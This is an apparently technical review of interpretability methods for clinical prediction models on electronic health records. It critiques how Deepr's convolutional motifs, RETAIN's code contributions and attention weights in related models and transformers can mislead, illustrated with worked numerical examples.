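Deepr's design comes from networks that classify text. Nguyen and colleagues turn a patient's history into a sentence in which each diagnosis or procedure is a word. They cut diagnosis codes to three characters, so F20.0 (paranoid schizophrenia) becomes F20 (schizophrenia), and they merge procedures into broader blocks. They replace every word that occurs fewer than 100 times in the database with RAREWORD. Special words mark transfers between departments or hospitals, and five others mark the time between visits: up to 1 month, 1–3, 3–6, 6–12, and more than 12 months.

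If we keep only her diagnoses, the invented patient from the first section becomes this sentence:

I10 E11 **12+m** R06 E11 I10 **3-6m** E11 I50 I11

Nguyen and colleagues leave the visits in order but shuffle the codes within each visit. They keep only the last 100 words of a long record, roughly ten visits.

The rest works like the convolutional network in the first section, with embeddings of 100 numbers. A filter that covers three words computes

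z_t = ReLU(b + Σ W_j x_{t+j}), summed over j = −1, 0, 1.

Here x_t is the embedding of the word at position t, W_j holds the filter's weights for the word j places away, and b is a constant bias.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with 1 for diabetes (E11), 2 for heart failure (I50) and 1 for acute kidney failure (N17). The filter has weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5 and a bias of −1. For the order E11, I50, N17, its response is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 2. For E11, N17, I50, it is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 1.5. The filter therefore responds more strongly when heart failure is in the middle.

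Max-pooling then keeps only each filter's largest response, and a classifier such as logistic regression converts a weighted sum of these maxima to a risk. If our filter's maximum of 2 has a classifier weight of 0.6 and everything else contributes −1, the total is 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 and the risk is 0.55. Training adjusts the embeddings, filters and classifier together. The best version of Deepr had 100 filters spanning three words, 100 spanning four and 100 spanning five.

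### Collecting the motifs

To find out what a filter detects, Nguyen and colleagues run it over many records, collect the code sequences that produce large responses, and keep those that are frequent and typical of one outcome. This summarizes the filter's behavior across patients, whereas by far the most common way to interpret such models was to show a few selected patient records, according to the review *Time Series Prediction using Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare* (2021).

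Nguyen and colleagues print three motifs for each of six filters. These are some of them.

| Filter | Motif |
|---|---|
| 26 | Type 2 diabetes; heart failure; acute kidney failure |
| 26 | Type 2 diabetes; vitamin D deficiency; atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) |
| 45 | Gap of up to 1 month; haemoperfusion (filtering toxins from the blood); dialysis care |
| 35 | Regional anaesthesia; operation on leg veins; varicose veins |
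| 10 | Exchange transfusion; atrial fibrillation; acute appendicitis |
| 33 | Emergency caesarean; gap of 3–6 months; maternal care for an abnormality of the pelvic organs |

The first motif is plausible because diabetes damages both the heart and the kidneys. The varicose-vein motif is also coherent, but it describes a single operation and its anaesthetic, so it may reflect how hospitals work more than how a disease develops.

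The appendicitis motif is odd because an exchange transfusion, which replaces a patient's blood with donor blood, has no obvious connection with an irregular heartbeat or an inflamed appendix. The labels may partly explain this. Nguyen and colleagues call procedure block 1910 "cerebral anesthesia" in their text but "sedation" in their table, so the table may give a whole block the name of one procedure in it. "Exchange transfusion" could then refer to a more ordinary kind of transfusion.

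A simpler possibility is that filter 10 responds to atrial fibrillation alone, and the other two codes in each motif just happen to be next to it. All three motifs printed for the filter contain atrial fibrillation, while the other codes range from sepsis to a time gap. In our example, a code with an embedding of 3 in the middle position would give a response of 2 even if both its neighbours had embeddings of 0. The list of motifs doesn't show whether the filter responds to one code or to a combination of three.

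The selection also makes the filters look more coherent. Nguyen and colleagues chose filters with large weights whose motifs often contained codes from three ICD-10 chapters: hormonal and metabolic diseases, circulatory diseases, and pregnancy. A filter chosen because its motifs contain many pregnancy codes will look like a pregnancy filter. The table includes six of the 300 filters and doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers the estimated risk.

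### Why a motif is not a sequence

A motif inside one visit is evidence only that the codes occurred together, because Nguyen and colleagues shuffle the codes within a visit to generate more potential motifs. A reader could easily take "diabetes, heart failure, kidney failure" for the course of a disease, but all six orders of these codes are equally likely after shuffling. Our filter responds with 2 to the two orders that have heart failure in the middle and with 1.5 to the other four, but this difference has no medical meaning.

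Shuffling also makes detection partly random. If a visit contains eight different codes, a random shuffle puts three particular ones side by side only about 11% of the time, so a three-word filter would miss the combination in most shuffles. The longer filters help somewhat, but the same patient could still get a different risk estimate and explanation after a reshuffle.

The visits themselves stay in order, but the printed motifs don't preserve that order, even when they contain a time gap and so look more like sequences. All 18 are in alphanumeric order, with digits before letters, which would be very unlikely if they were printed as they occurred in the records. The caesarean motif reads as an operation, a wait of several months and then further care. In the records, the pelvic abnormality may have come before the gap and the caesarean after it, or both codes may belong to the same visit.

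### What the accuracy shows

The data came from a private hospital chain in Australia and covered 590,546 admissions of about 300,000 patients. Nguyen and colleagues identified 4,993 patients who had an unplanned readmission within six months of discharge, and picked one random control for each. They trained on 6,666 of these patients, used 1,660 for tuning and tested on another 1,660. Half of the test patients had been readmitted, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

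| Model | Without time gaps | With time gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| Deepr, random starting embeddings | 0.754 | 0.753 |
| Deepr, embeddings pretrained with word2vec | 0.750 | 0.756 |

With time gaps, Deepr's lead over logistic regression is at most 1.5 percentage points, or about 25 of the 1,660 test patients. A new random sample of that size would typically shift each accuracy by about one point. The lead is probably real, though, because Azzalini, Dolci and Vagaggini (2023) later found a similar one in *An Interpretable Deep-Learning Framework for Predicting Hospital Readmissions From Electronic Health Records*. They trained Deepr ten times on the intensive-care database MIMIC-III. Its average accuracy was 0.806 for readmission within 30 days and 0.804 within 180 days, compared with 0.782 and 0.789 for logistic regression.

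Deepr's small lead over code counts may not come from combinations of codes. It could also come from embeddings, which let Deepr treat related codes alike, or from max-pooling, which ignores how often a code recurs. Nguyen and colleagues argue that motifs matter as well as individual words, because a two-dimensional map of Deepr's patient representations separates the two groups more cleanly than a map based on code counts. But all of Deepr's layers contribute to that map. A better test would train the same network with filters one word long. If its accuracy stayed at 0.75, the combinations would be unnecessary.

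Nguyen and colleagues chose their controls at random, without matching for age or illness. So a filter that detects any long-term illness would help to separate the groups, even if the particular combination in its motif added no risk.

Nguyen and colleagues' results on time gaps come closest to testing the motifs. Several motifs contain a gap, and the researchers interpret one as showing that patients with type 2 diabetes are readmitted within one to three months. Yet adding time gaps to the input barely changed Deepr's accuracy, while logistic regression gained 1.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Deepr may not benefit because it keeps only the strongest responses. Since Deepr predicts about as well without the gaps, their appearance in a motif is poor evidence that timing affects the risk.

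Nguyen and colleagues interpret the motifs themselves, without a panel of clinicians, and report no removal test. Some of the motifs are plausible, but we don't know whether they are faithful.

### One filter, several patterns

Reading a filter as a motif assumes that each filter detects one kind of pattern. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) tested this assumption in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, using networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. These networks have almost the same structure as Deepr: embeddings, one layer of short filters, max-pooling over the whole text and a linear classifier.

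Their method splits a filter's response into the contribution of each word. For our three codes in the order E11, I50, N17, the contributions are 0.5, 2 and 0.5 before the bias. The researchers then group phrases with similar splits. For one filter trained on restaurant and business reviews, the phrases fell into two groups. In 83% of them, the third word contributed most, as in "was super intriguing". In the other 17%, the first two words contributed most, as in "go wrong when", from sentences such as "you can't go wrong when...". Both groups signal a good review but otherwise have little in common.

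A Deepr filter could similarly respond to heart failure with diabetes and, less often, to something unrelated that also predicts readmission. Nguyen and colleagues keep only the frequent motifs, so the unrelated, rarer ones might never appear in their table. Grouping the motifs by each code's contribution would be an easy way to check for this, and would also show whether filter 10 depends on atrial fibrillation alone.

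Jacovi and colleagues also found that certain words lower a filter's score. In one filter, "is extremely useful" scored 9.5 and "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" contributed −3.4. A medical filter might likewise respond to kidney failure except when a particular procedure appears next to it. A list of the inputs that produce the strongest responses omits such exceptions, just as a list of an embedding coordinate's top codes omits the codes that lower it.

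The same problem affects other kinds of network. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activated a single unit of a language model could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and something quite different in another. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) traces part of the problem to looking only at strong responses, which tests whether the inputs that activate a unit fit its label, but not whether other inputs that fit the label also activate it. Strong responses therefore don't show how often filter 26 fails to respond to patients who have diabetes, heart failure and kidney failure together.

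The 83% and 17% come from reviews, not medical records, so they don't measure how common mixed filters are in Deepr. But training adjusts each filter only to improve the prediction, so a filter need not specialise in one disease. It can detect two unrelated patterns that both precede readmission.

### What max-pooling hides

Max-pooling passes on one number per filter, so in our example the classifier receives a 2 whether the codes appeared once or at five visits, and whether they last appeared a week or four years ago. Nguyen and colleagues call this way of handling long histories "rather simplistic" and suggest giving recent events more weight.

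Every filter also passes on its highest score, even when nothing in the record matches it well. Jacovi and colleagues call the phrases behind these weak scores accidental. They estimated a threshold for each filter and set every maximum below it to zero. This discarded about 44% of the values in a model of film reviews, and accuracy rose slightly. If we highlight each filter's best match in a patient's record, many of the highlights may therefore be irrelevant. Jacovi and colleagues expect such thresholds in any network that pools over the whole input, as Deepr does.

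Azzalini and colleagues tried to turn the maxima into a score for each code. They cite the 2018 work as a reason not to read filters directly as motifs. Their model adds a memory to the convolution but still uses max-pooling. For each filter, they record which code produced the largest response. To score a code, they set all the filters recorded for that code to zero and measure how much the predicted probability changes.

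This shows how much the prediction depends on those filters, but deleting the code can have a different effect. Suppose the patient with a risk of 0.55 also has an earlier visit containing the same three codes in an order that gives 1.5. Setting the filter to zero lowers the risk to 0.27. But if we delete heart failure from the later visit only, the filter still outputs 1.5 because of the earlier visit, and the risk is 0.48 if nothing else changes. The method would therefore attribute 28 percentage points of risk to the later heart-failure code, although deleting it lowers the risk by only 7.

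The opposite error is also possible, because a code whose response is slightly smaller than another's on every filter scores zero. Azzalini and colleagues report the scores for one patient, who had a predicted readmission risk of 93% and was readmitted. Acute respiratory failure scores 18.9 points and a resistant staphylococcal blood infection 12.4, but 12 of the 30 codes score zero for both outcomes, including severe sepsis and mechanical ventilation during the first of the two admissions shown. Acute kidney failure scores zero in that admission and 6 points in the next. A doctor could take a zero to mean that the condition didn't matter, when it may only mean that another code produced a slightly larger response.

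### Can filters recover motifs that are really there?

Nobody knows the true motifs in a hospital's records, so researchers can't check Deepr's list against them. In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) solved this problem for DNA by inserting one to five known motifs, drawn from a set of 12, into each random sequence. They trained networks to detect which motifs each sequence contained, then compared the 30 first-layer filters with the inserted motifs.

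| Positions pooled at a time in the first layer | AUC | Filters that match a known motif | Filters that match a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |

Networks with different amounts of pooling predicted almost equally well, but in some of them the filters were nearly useless for identifying the motifs. With little pooling, later layers can locate partial matches and combine them, so no single filter has to hold a whole motif. Heavy pooling removes the location information, so the filters have to learn complete motifs. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network's filters are readable.

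This is partly encouraging for Deepr, because it has a single convolution layer and pools over the whole record. But the share of matching filters fell from 98% to 89% when Koo and Eddy increased the number of filters from 30 to 120, and Deepr has 300. DNA motifs also have a fixed order, unlike Deepr's shuffled codes.

The middle row of the table shows that plausible matches can mislead. Nearly half of those filters resembled a motif in a standard catalogue, but only 13% matched one that was in the data. Recognising a familiar disease combination in a Deepr filter could be just as misleading. Catalogue matching remains common in genetics. For example, *WTKO-CNN* (2026) uses it to interpret filters from five training runs. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) instead adds training penalties that stop two filters from learning the same stretch of a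 motif. Planting artificial combinations of codes in real records would be a straightforward way to apply Koo and Eddy's test in medicine.

### Later tests on medical records

*Developing the Temporal Graph Convolutional Neural Network Model to Predict Hip Replacement* (Hancox, Clegg and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Leeds, comes closest to testing convolutional motifs in coded records. It represents each patient as a network of codes, with connections that record the time from one code to the next. The model's filters slide over successive visits, so the patterns contain information about order and timing. Yet removing the elapsed times lowered the AUC only from 0.69 to 0.68. The researchers stress that calibration suffered. In validation, the calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 0.69 to 0.59, but that drop is smaller than the standard deviation of the full model's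 slope across training runs, which was 0.13.

*Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* (Hancox, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared several ways of showing which parts of a history influence the model. One test replaced the trained weights with random noise, which should greatly change any explanation that reflects the model. One method mapped the responses of the most informative filter back onto the visits. Its result hardly changed, with a score of 0.03, so it would produce nearly the same picture for a model that had learned nothing. Another method multiplied that filter's weights directly by the patient's record, and its result changed far more, with a score of 15.89.

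The scores for how strongly each method reacted to altered codes aren't comparable, because Hancox and colleagues swapped an existing code to test the direct method and added a new code to test the others. The direct method scored around 24, and the others scored 5 or 6. The direct method also leaves out all the layers after the filters, so it can't show whether a pattern raises or lowers the risk. None of the tests removed a highlighted pattern to see whether the prediction changed.

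Prescriptions were common in the patterns that the direct method picked out, which may reflect how doctors treat joint pain more than how hips deteriorate. Seven clinicians found the pictures useful for explaining predictions but too complex for making decisions, especially when the patient had a long history. In the more recent *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) look for patterns in a trained model's internal activity instead of its filters. They give each pattern an explicit time window, test its faithfulness and have four clinicians rate it.

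## Attention designed to be read: the RETAIN model

Deepr's max-pooling makes it hard to work out how much a single code added to a patient's risk. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed RETAIN so that this amount can be calculated. The model gives each code in a patient's history a positive or negative number, and these numbers, plus a constant, add up exactly to the score that it converts to a risk. Several later models copy or modify this design.

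### How RETAIN computes a risk

In the usual attention model of the time, a recurrent network first combined the visits, and attention then weighted its hidden states, so a weight on one visit was partly a weight on earlier ones. In RETAIN, Choi and colleagues instead gave each visit its own embedding and used recurrent networks only to compute the weights.

The model first adds the embeddings of the codes in each visit, v_j = Σ e_k, without applying ReLU or any other function to the sum. A recurrent network then processes the visits from latest to earliest and produces a state g_j for each. A weighted sum of the numbers in g_j gives the visit a score, and softmax turns the scores into the visit weights α_j.

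A second recurrent network also runs backwards and produces its own state, h_j, for each visit. From this the model computes

β_j = tanh(W_β h_j + b_β),

where tanh squeezes every value to between −1 and 1. β_j has one number for each coordinate of the embedding, so it can weaken a coordinate at a particular visit or reverse its sign. The model then forms a single weighted sum,

c = Σ α_j (β_j ⊙ v_j),

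where ⊙ means multiplying two lists position by position. The risk is the logistic function of z = w · c + b, where w is a list of output weights and b is a constant.

Choi and colleagues compare the backward order to a doctor who starts with the present and works back through the chart. The order also has a technical purpose. If the networks ran forwards, they would process the first visit before any other, so its score and β could not depend on later visits. Running backwards moves this limitation to the latest visit, whose β depends on that visit alone. The furosemide prescribed in June would have the same β whether or not the patient had high blood pressure in March.

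### The contribution of a single code

Because v_j is a plain sum, we can replace it with the embeddings of its codes and rearrange the score:

z = b + Σ_j Σ_k α_j w · (β_j ⊙ e_k),

where the inner sum runs over the codes in visit j. Each term belongs to one code at one visit. This term is the code's contribution:

ω_jk = α_j w · (β_j ⊙ e_k).

Suppose a patient has code A in visit 1 and codes B and C in visit 2, with embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 1) and C = (0, −1). The visit weights α are 0.2 for visit 1 and 0.8 for visit 2, and the vectors β are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), respectively. The output weights are (2, 1) and the constant is −1.

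| Code | Visit | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 × (2 × 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 × 0) | 0.20 |
| B | 2 | 0.8 × (2 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 × 1) | 0.80 |
| C | 2 | 0.8 × (2 × 0.8 × 0 − 1 × 0.2 × 1) | −0.16 |

The contributions add up to 0.84. Adding the constant gives z = −0.16, which corresponds to a risk of 0.46. Contributions are measured in log-odds, not percentage points of risk, so B's 0.8 multiplies the odds (the risk divided by one minus the risk) by about 2.2.

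The derivation would fail if RETAIN applied ReLU to each visit, as Med2Vec does. The embedding of visit 2 is (0.5, 0) because B's 1 and C's −1 cancel at the second coordinate. After ReLU, B alone would give (0.5, 1) and C alone would give (0, 0), which sum to (0.5, 1) instead of (0.5, 0). C would then affect the embedding only by cancelling part of B, and the model would have no separate term for either code.

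The visit weights are less informative than the contributions. In a published review for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *RETAIN* (2016), one reviewer points out that multiplying α by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves the result unchanged. Softmax restricts this by making the visit weights add up to one, but does not prevent it. In the example, visit weights of 1/3 and 2/3 with β of (0.3, 0.3) and (0.96, 0.24) produce exactly the same contributions and risk, but visit 2 now has twice the weight of visit 1 instead of four times. Another training run could produce either version, so a chart of α alone is unreliable even as a ranking of how much each visit matters.

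### Predicting heart failure

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, a Californian health system. They selected 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 controls of similar age, sex and location. The input was 18 months of diagnoses, drugs and procedures, merged into 615 groups. They tested the models on 15% of the patients.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on code counts | 0.790 |
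| Simple neural network on code counts | 0.826 |
| Recurrent network | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent network with one backward attention weight per visit | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | 0.8705 |

Each AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the last three models are indistinguishable. RETAIN's most solid result is that, at least on this task, a model whose score splits exactly into contributions from individual codes predicted as well as one whose score does not.

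RETAIN's lead over logistic regression is harder to interpret. The regression received only the total count of each code, and a NIPS reviewer objected that standard methods exist for giving such a model information about time. Part of the gap may come from the regression's lack of this information. Adding the time since the first visit to RETAIN's own inputs raised its AUC by only 0.003.

The same reviewer called the design of the task a "fundamental mistake", because the 18 months of input end on the date of diagnosis. To prepare a new patient's record in the same way, a doctor would need to know when that patient would develop heart failure. The window also includes the last weeks before diagnosis, when doctors may already have been investigating the heart, as in the invented patient's June visit.

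Another reviewer suspected that the input included heart-failure codes from after the diagnosis. The published paper uses only data from before the diagnosis date, which answers most of this objection. However, the rule for setting that date required three visits with a heart-failure code within 12 months, and if the first two codes were more than 12 months apart, the count restarted from the second. A heart-failure code from 15 months before the official diagnosis could therefore fall within the input window. Choi and colleagues do not mention removing such codes.

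### One patient, three charts

The evidence for interpretability comes from one patient in the test set who developed heart failure. The patient's record at first listed only a skin disorder, a benign skin growth and its removal. Later it listed an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. RETAIN predicted a heart-failure risk of 0.2474, about twice the share of heart-failure patients in the study. A chart of how much each code contributed to the prediction shows small values for the early skin codes and large positive values for the recent heart codes.

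The chart is plausible, but a cardiologist would have picked the same codes without seeing the model. One reviewer asked why the skin disorder and the removal of the growth began to lower the predicted risk at more recent visits. The published discussion of the chart doesn't explain this.

For the second chart, Choi and colleagues reversed the order of the patient's visits, so that the heart problems came first and the skin problems last. The predicted risk fell to 9.0%, and the heart codes contributed less, so RETAIN uses the order of events. Logistic regression on code counts would have given both versions the same risk, but any recurrent network could use the order too. The test also does not show that RETAIN divides the contributions correctly among the codes.

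For the third chart, Choi and colleagues added two kinds of drug for an irregular heartbeat, antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants, from day 219 onwards. Both had negative contributions, and the predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. This is the best evidence of the three charts, because the direction of the contributions agrees with the effect of changing the input. But the fall is only three percentage points, in one patient. Choi and colleagues take it to suggest that proper medication can reduce the patient's risk, although they tested this only by editing the record.

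Two NIPS reviewers found this evidence insufficient. One wrote that the evaluation of interpretability contained "only anecdotes" and asked whether people had found the predictions easier to understand. The other wanted examples from more than one patient and a comparison with the explanations from logistic regression, an older and simpler method that scores each code with a coefficient. RETAIN's advantage should be that its scores vary with the patient and the visit, but one patient's chart isn't enough to tell whether that variation is informative.

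### Why deleting a code can have a different effect

The medication chart also shows RETAIN's main weakness. Adding the drugs reduced the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit. Each contribution is calculated from α, β, the output weights and the code's embedding, with no term for drugs. The output weights and embeddings are fixed after training, so adding the drugs must have changed α or β. Part of the drugs' effect on the risk therefore passed through the attention weights, and it appears in the chart as a change in the contributions of the two heart diseases.

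Choi and colleagues derive the contributions by holding α and β fixed, "as the attention of doctors". But RETAIN computes both from the codes in the record, so deleting a code can change them too. A code's contribution is therefore one term in the current score, and does not generally equal how much the score would change if the code were deleted.

In the worked example, deleting B with attention fixed removes 0.8 from the score and lowers the risk from 0.46 to 0.28. But deleting B also changes the embedding of visit 2 from (0.5, 0) to (0, −1), so the recurrent networks receive a different input. Suppose that α shifts from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4) and β stays the same. A's contribution then triples to 0.6, C's shrinks to −0.08, and the risk is 0.38. Deleting B therefore lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, less than half of the 18 calculated with attention fixed.

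A larger shift in α could even raise the risk instead of lowering it. If α became (0.9, 0.1), the risk would be 0.47, slightly higher than before, although B had by far the largest positive contribution. β can shift as well.

These shifts are invented, and they may be much smaller in real records. Choi and colleagues could have measured them by deleting each code, running RETAIN again and comparing the new risk with the risk implied by the formula, but they report no such comparison. Such removal tests are also central to the wider dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction.

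The problem is closely related to interactions between codes. A NIPS reviewer asked how RETAIN could identify them, since it scores codes one at a time. RETAIN can represent interactions, because B changes how much A counts in the example, but its formula has no term for the pair. *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention* (Kamal, Yin and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed PAVE, a model that scores pairs of events. PAVE computes the attention from event i to event j, α_ij, and then weights the result by γ_i in the prediction. The pair's score is γ_i α_ij, so weights of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.15.

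This score cannot be negative, so it does not show whether a pair raises or lowers the risk. It also leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply, so a pair can have a large score but hardly affect the prediction if its vector has little connection with the output. RETAIN's formula avoids both faults by including the embedding and the output weights.

### Weights on visits that are already mixed

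Some successors kept the attention weights but gave up the exact split. In *Dipole*, Ma, You and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent network that reads the record in both directions, so each visit's hidden state can contain information from earlier and later visits. They then weighted these states with attention, and tried computing each weight from the state alone or by comparing it with the latest visit's state.

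On insurance claims from 22,820 people with diabetes, the best version of Dipole predicted the categories of codes at the next visit with an accuracy of 0.465, compared with 0.449 for the same network without attention and 0.437 for RETAIN. Dipole gives each visit a weight but can't divide that weight among the visit's codes.

To show that the weights are meaningful, Ma and colleagues plot them for five patients and discuss one. Dipole had to predict this patient's sixth visit, which listed hypertensive heart disease and diabetes.

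| Visit | Diagnoses | Weight on this visit's state | Weight as Ma and colleagues assign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High blood pressure; digestive and chest symptoms; screening | 0.24 | none |
| 2 | High blood pressure | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Abnormal blood fats; low blood pressure | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 4 | High blood pressure; preventive measures | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Diabetes | none | 0.38 |

Ma and colleagues treat the state at each visit as an estimate of the next visit, so they shift each weight to the next visit. The large weights then fall on high blood pressure and diabetes, which fits the sixth visit well, and they conclude that Dipole has learned accurate weights. In the model's equations, however, the weights multiply the states of visits 1 to 4, and the fifth visit enters the prediction separately. Without the shift, the visit with only high blood pressure has the smallest weight,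 and the one with low blood pressure has almost four times that weight. Because each state mixes several visits, we can't tell from the weights alone which assignment is right.

*TA-RNN* (Al Olaimat and Bozdag, 2024) stays closer to RETAIN. It computes α and β from one recurrent network instead of two and adds the time between visits to the input. Like RETAIN, it multiplies the weights by the visits' own data, but it then passes the sum through a layer with ReLU, so the score can no longer be split exactly into contributions from each input. Its AUC for predicting deaths among 7,537 patients in MIMIC-III was 0.733, compared with 0.731 for RETAIN.

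Al Olaimat and Bozdag interpret the weights on data from a research study of Alzheimer's disease, which records test scores instead of billing codes. On average across the test set, the largest weights were on four measures of memory, thinking and daily functioning. For most patients, the last two of six visits had the most weight. One patient who developed the disease showed the same pattern. Doctors use such measures to diagnose dementia, so the result is plausible, but it would be surprising if a working model ignored them.

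A version without attention predicted almost equally well. Its F2 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms but penalises missed cases more, was within 0.004 of the full model's in all four settings, while repeated runs typically differed by 0.02 to 0.04. The full model's performance is therefore no evidence that its attention weights identify the right visits or measures, although the weights do affect its output.

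### Changing the record and running the model again

*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) presents an interactive display built around a modified RETAIN. A user can open a patient's record, add or delete codes, move a visit to another date and see the new predicted risk. The program recomputes the attention weights after each edit, so the user sees the full effect of deleting a code, including the part that RETAIN's contribution formula leaves out. The displayed contributions still come from that formula, so a code's contribution may not match the change in risk when the user deletes that code.

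The modified model, RetainEX, uses one table of embeddings to compute α and β and another for the weighted sum. This lets users correct the model. If a doctor thinks a code should count for more, the program retrains only the second table and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Deleting a code still changes the attention weights, because every code is in both tables.

Kwon and colleagues trained RetainEX on Korean insurance records. They used the first six months of a year to predict a first diagnosis of heart failure in the rest of the year, so the input did not depend on the diagnosis date, unlike in the original RETAIN study. RetainEX had an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.905 for RETAIN. Without information about time, its AUC was 0.946, and they credit the second table for that gain over RETAIN. But this version also reads the record in both directions, which RETAIN does not, so the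 comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

In a demonstration of the tool, a fictitious analyst examines a real patient who developed heart failure, although the model had predicted a risk of only 0.076. The analyst deletes injuries and the related drugs, moves some visits closer together, and retrains the model to raise the contributions of high blood pressure, aspirin, a blood test and coronary disease. The predicted risk rises to 0.600. Because she changed both the record and the model, we can't tell whether the injuries had kept the model from detecting the heart disease. The higher contributions don't confirm her explanation either, because she retrained the model to raise them.

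The tool did allow a more careful test, changing one thing at a time. Bai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Healthcare via Capturing Disease Progression through Time* (2018), ran one on their own model, Timeline. Timeline learns how quickly each code loses influence:

δ = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − μΔt))),

where Δt is the number of days between the code and the visit to be predicted, θ sets the starting influence and μ sets how fast it fades. Training starts with θ = 1 and μ = 0.1 for every code, which gives an influence of 0.73 on the first day and 0.12 after 30 days.

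Bai and colleagues made up a patient with two codes, breast cancer and high cholesterol, and used Timeline to predict the main reason for the next hospital admission. They kept the cholesterol code at 10 days before the admission and moved the cancer code back in time. When the cancer code was less than 60 days old, Timeline confidently predicted a tumour. When it was more than 80 days old, Timeline confidently predicted heart or circulatory disease. The date clearly drives this prediction, which a chart of weights could not establish.

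The result is medically strange, because a breast-cancer diagnosis from three months ago is still highly relevant. The training data may explain it. All 161,366 patients in the source database had been diagnosed with breast cancer, so an old cancer code did little to distinguish one patient from another.

The learned curves need the same caution, because they show how long a code helps Timeline predict the next admission, which can be very different from how long the disease lasts. Among the six curves Bai and colleagues show, the influence of flu disappears within about 20 days and that of alcoholic liver cirrhosis after about 100, while the influence of heart failure rises. They present this as agreement with medical knowledge, but cirrhosis is usually permanent. High blood pressure is also a long-term condition, yet its influence starts low and fades quickly, which they explain by how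 common it is.

Timeline also assigns a weight to each code in a patient's record. This weight determines how much of the code's embedding enters a recurrent network. Unlike a contribution in RETAIN, it doesn't show what the network does with the embedding, or whether the code makes a particular diagnosis more or less likely.

### When opposite results both look sensible

Kwon and colleagues also added up RetainEX's contributions over all the heart-failure patients and compared the top codes with the medical literature. High blood pressure and coronary disease ranked high, as did bisoprolol and carvedilol, two drugs for heart disease. Amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, also scored high, and Kwon and colleagues explain that high blood pressure is a major cause of heart failure.

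Fang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Attention Network for Medical Condition Identification*, found the opposite sign for amlodipine in a RETAIN-inspired model of moderate chronic kidney disease. In the one patient they discuss, amlodipine lowered the predicted risk, which they attribute to taking proper medication. The two models predict different diseases, so both results may be faithful. But high blood pressure damages both the kidneys and the heart, so either explanation would have worked for either sign. A check against medical knowledge is weak if it can explain the same drug both raising and lowering the risk.

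In the same patient, a routine office visit on one date had a contribution of −0.44, the largest in the table by magnitude. The visit may indicate that the patient's doctor found nothing urgent. It is unlikely to have protected the kidneys itself.

Fang and colleagues' formula is simpler than RETAIN's. It calculates a code's contribution by multiplying three attention weights (for the type of code, the visit and the code itself) by a fixed number that depends only on the code. Attention weights are always positive, so a code that lowers the risk for one patient lowers it for every patient. In RETAIN, β can reverse the sign of a code's contribution from one visit to the next.

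The fixed-attention problem is also unavoidable in this model. Softmax makes the weights within a visit add up to 1, so deleting a code always changes the weights of the others. For example, if a visit contains two codes with weights of 0.5 each, deleting one raises the other's weight to 1.

The contributions did help to expose a flaw in the task that the AUC alone would not have shown. Averaged over all patients, the code that raised the risk most was moderate chronic kidney disease, the condition the model was supposed to predict. More than 100,000 of the 292,968 people in the data already had this code. Fang and colleagues call this the "most obvious situation", but it also means that the model's AUC of about 0.9 partly reflects its ability to repeat an old diagnosis.

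### Attention in transformers

Transformers moved further from RETAIN's design. *BEHRT* describes a model trained on the diagnoses and ages of 1.6 million British patients to predict 301 conditions. Every layer mixes information between the diagnoses, so the final score cannot be split exactly into contributions from individual codes. *BEHRT* presents attention scores from the last layer as evidence of interpretability and describes them as showing how past diseases influence later ones. Because of the mixing, a high score at the position for diabetes may reflect other diagnoses. The scores show which positions the last layer connects, but testing influence would require changing the diagnoses.

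Researchers still build on this architecture. *Extending BEHRT to UK Biobank* re-implements it as a baseline for comparing modelling decisions. In *DT-BEHRT*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to make it reflect how doctors think about organ systems. Their model adds a summary token for a chapter of the diagnosis classification, such as circulatory diseases, if the patient has enough different codes in that chapter. Each summary token can attend only to itself and to diagnoses from its own chapter. A final attention step weighs the summary tokens together with tokens that represent the visits.

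A large weight on the circulatory token is harder to interpret than it looks because the model does not fully separate the organ systems. The diagnosis codes can attend to all the other codes in the record, including drugs and diagnoses from other chapters. After the first layer, a heart diagnosis may therefore carry information about the kidneys into the circulatory token. A summary of the whole record also reaches the prediction without passing through the final attention step, so the weights on the organ systems cover only part of what the model uses.

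On MIMIC-III, DT-BEHRT predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.921, compared with 0.872 for BEHRT. Li and colleagues use case studies to argue that DT-BEHRT matches clinicians' reasoning. Ten years earlier, the NIPS reviewers had found the same kind of evidence insufficient for RETAIN.

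## Removal tests: do the highlighted codes drive the prediction?

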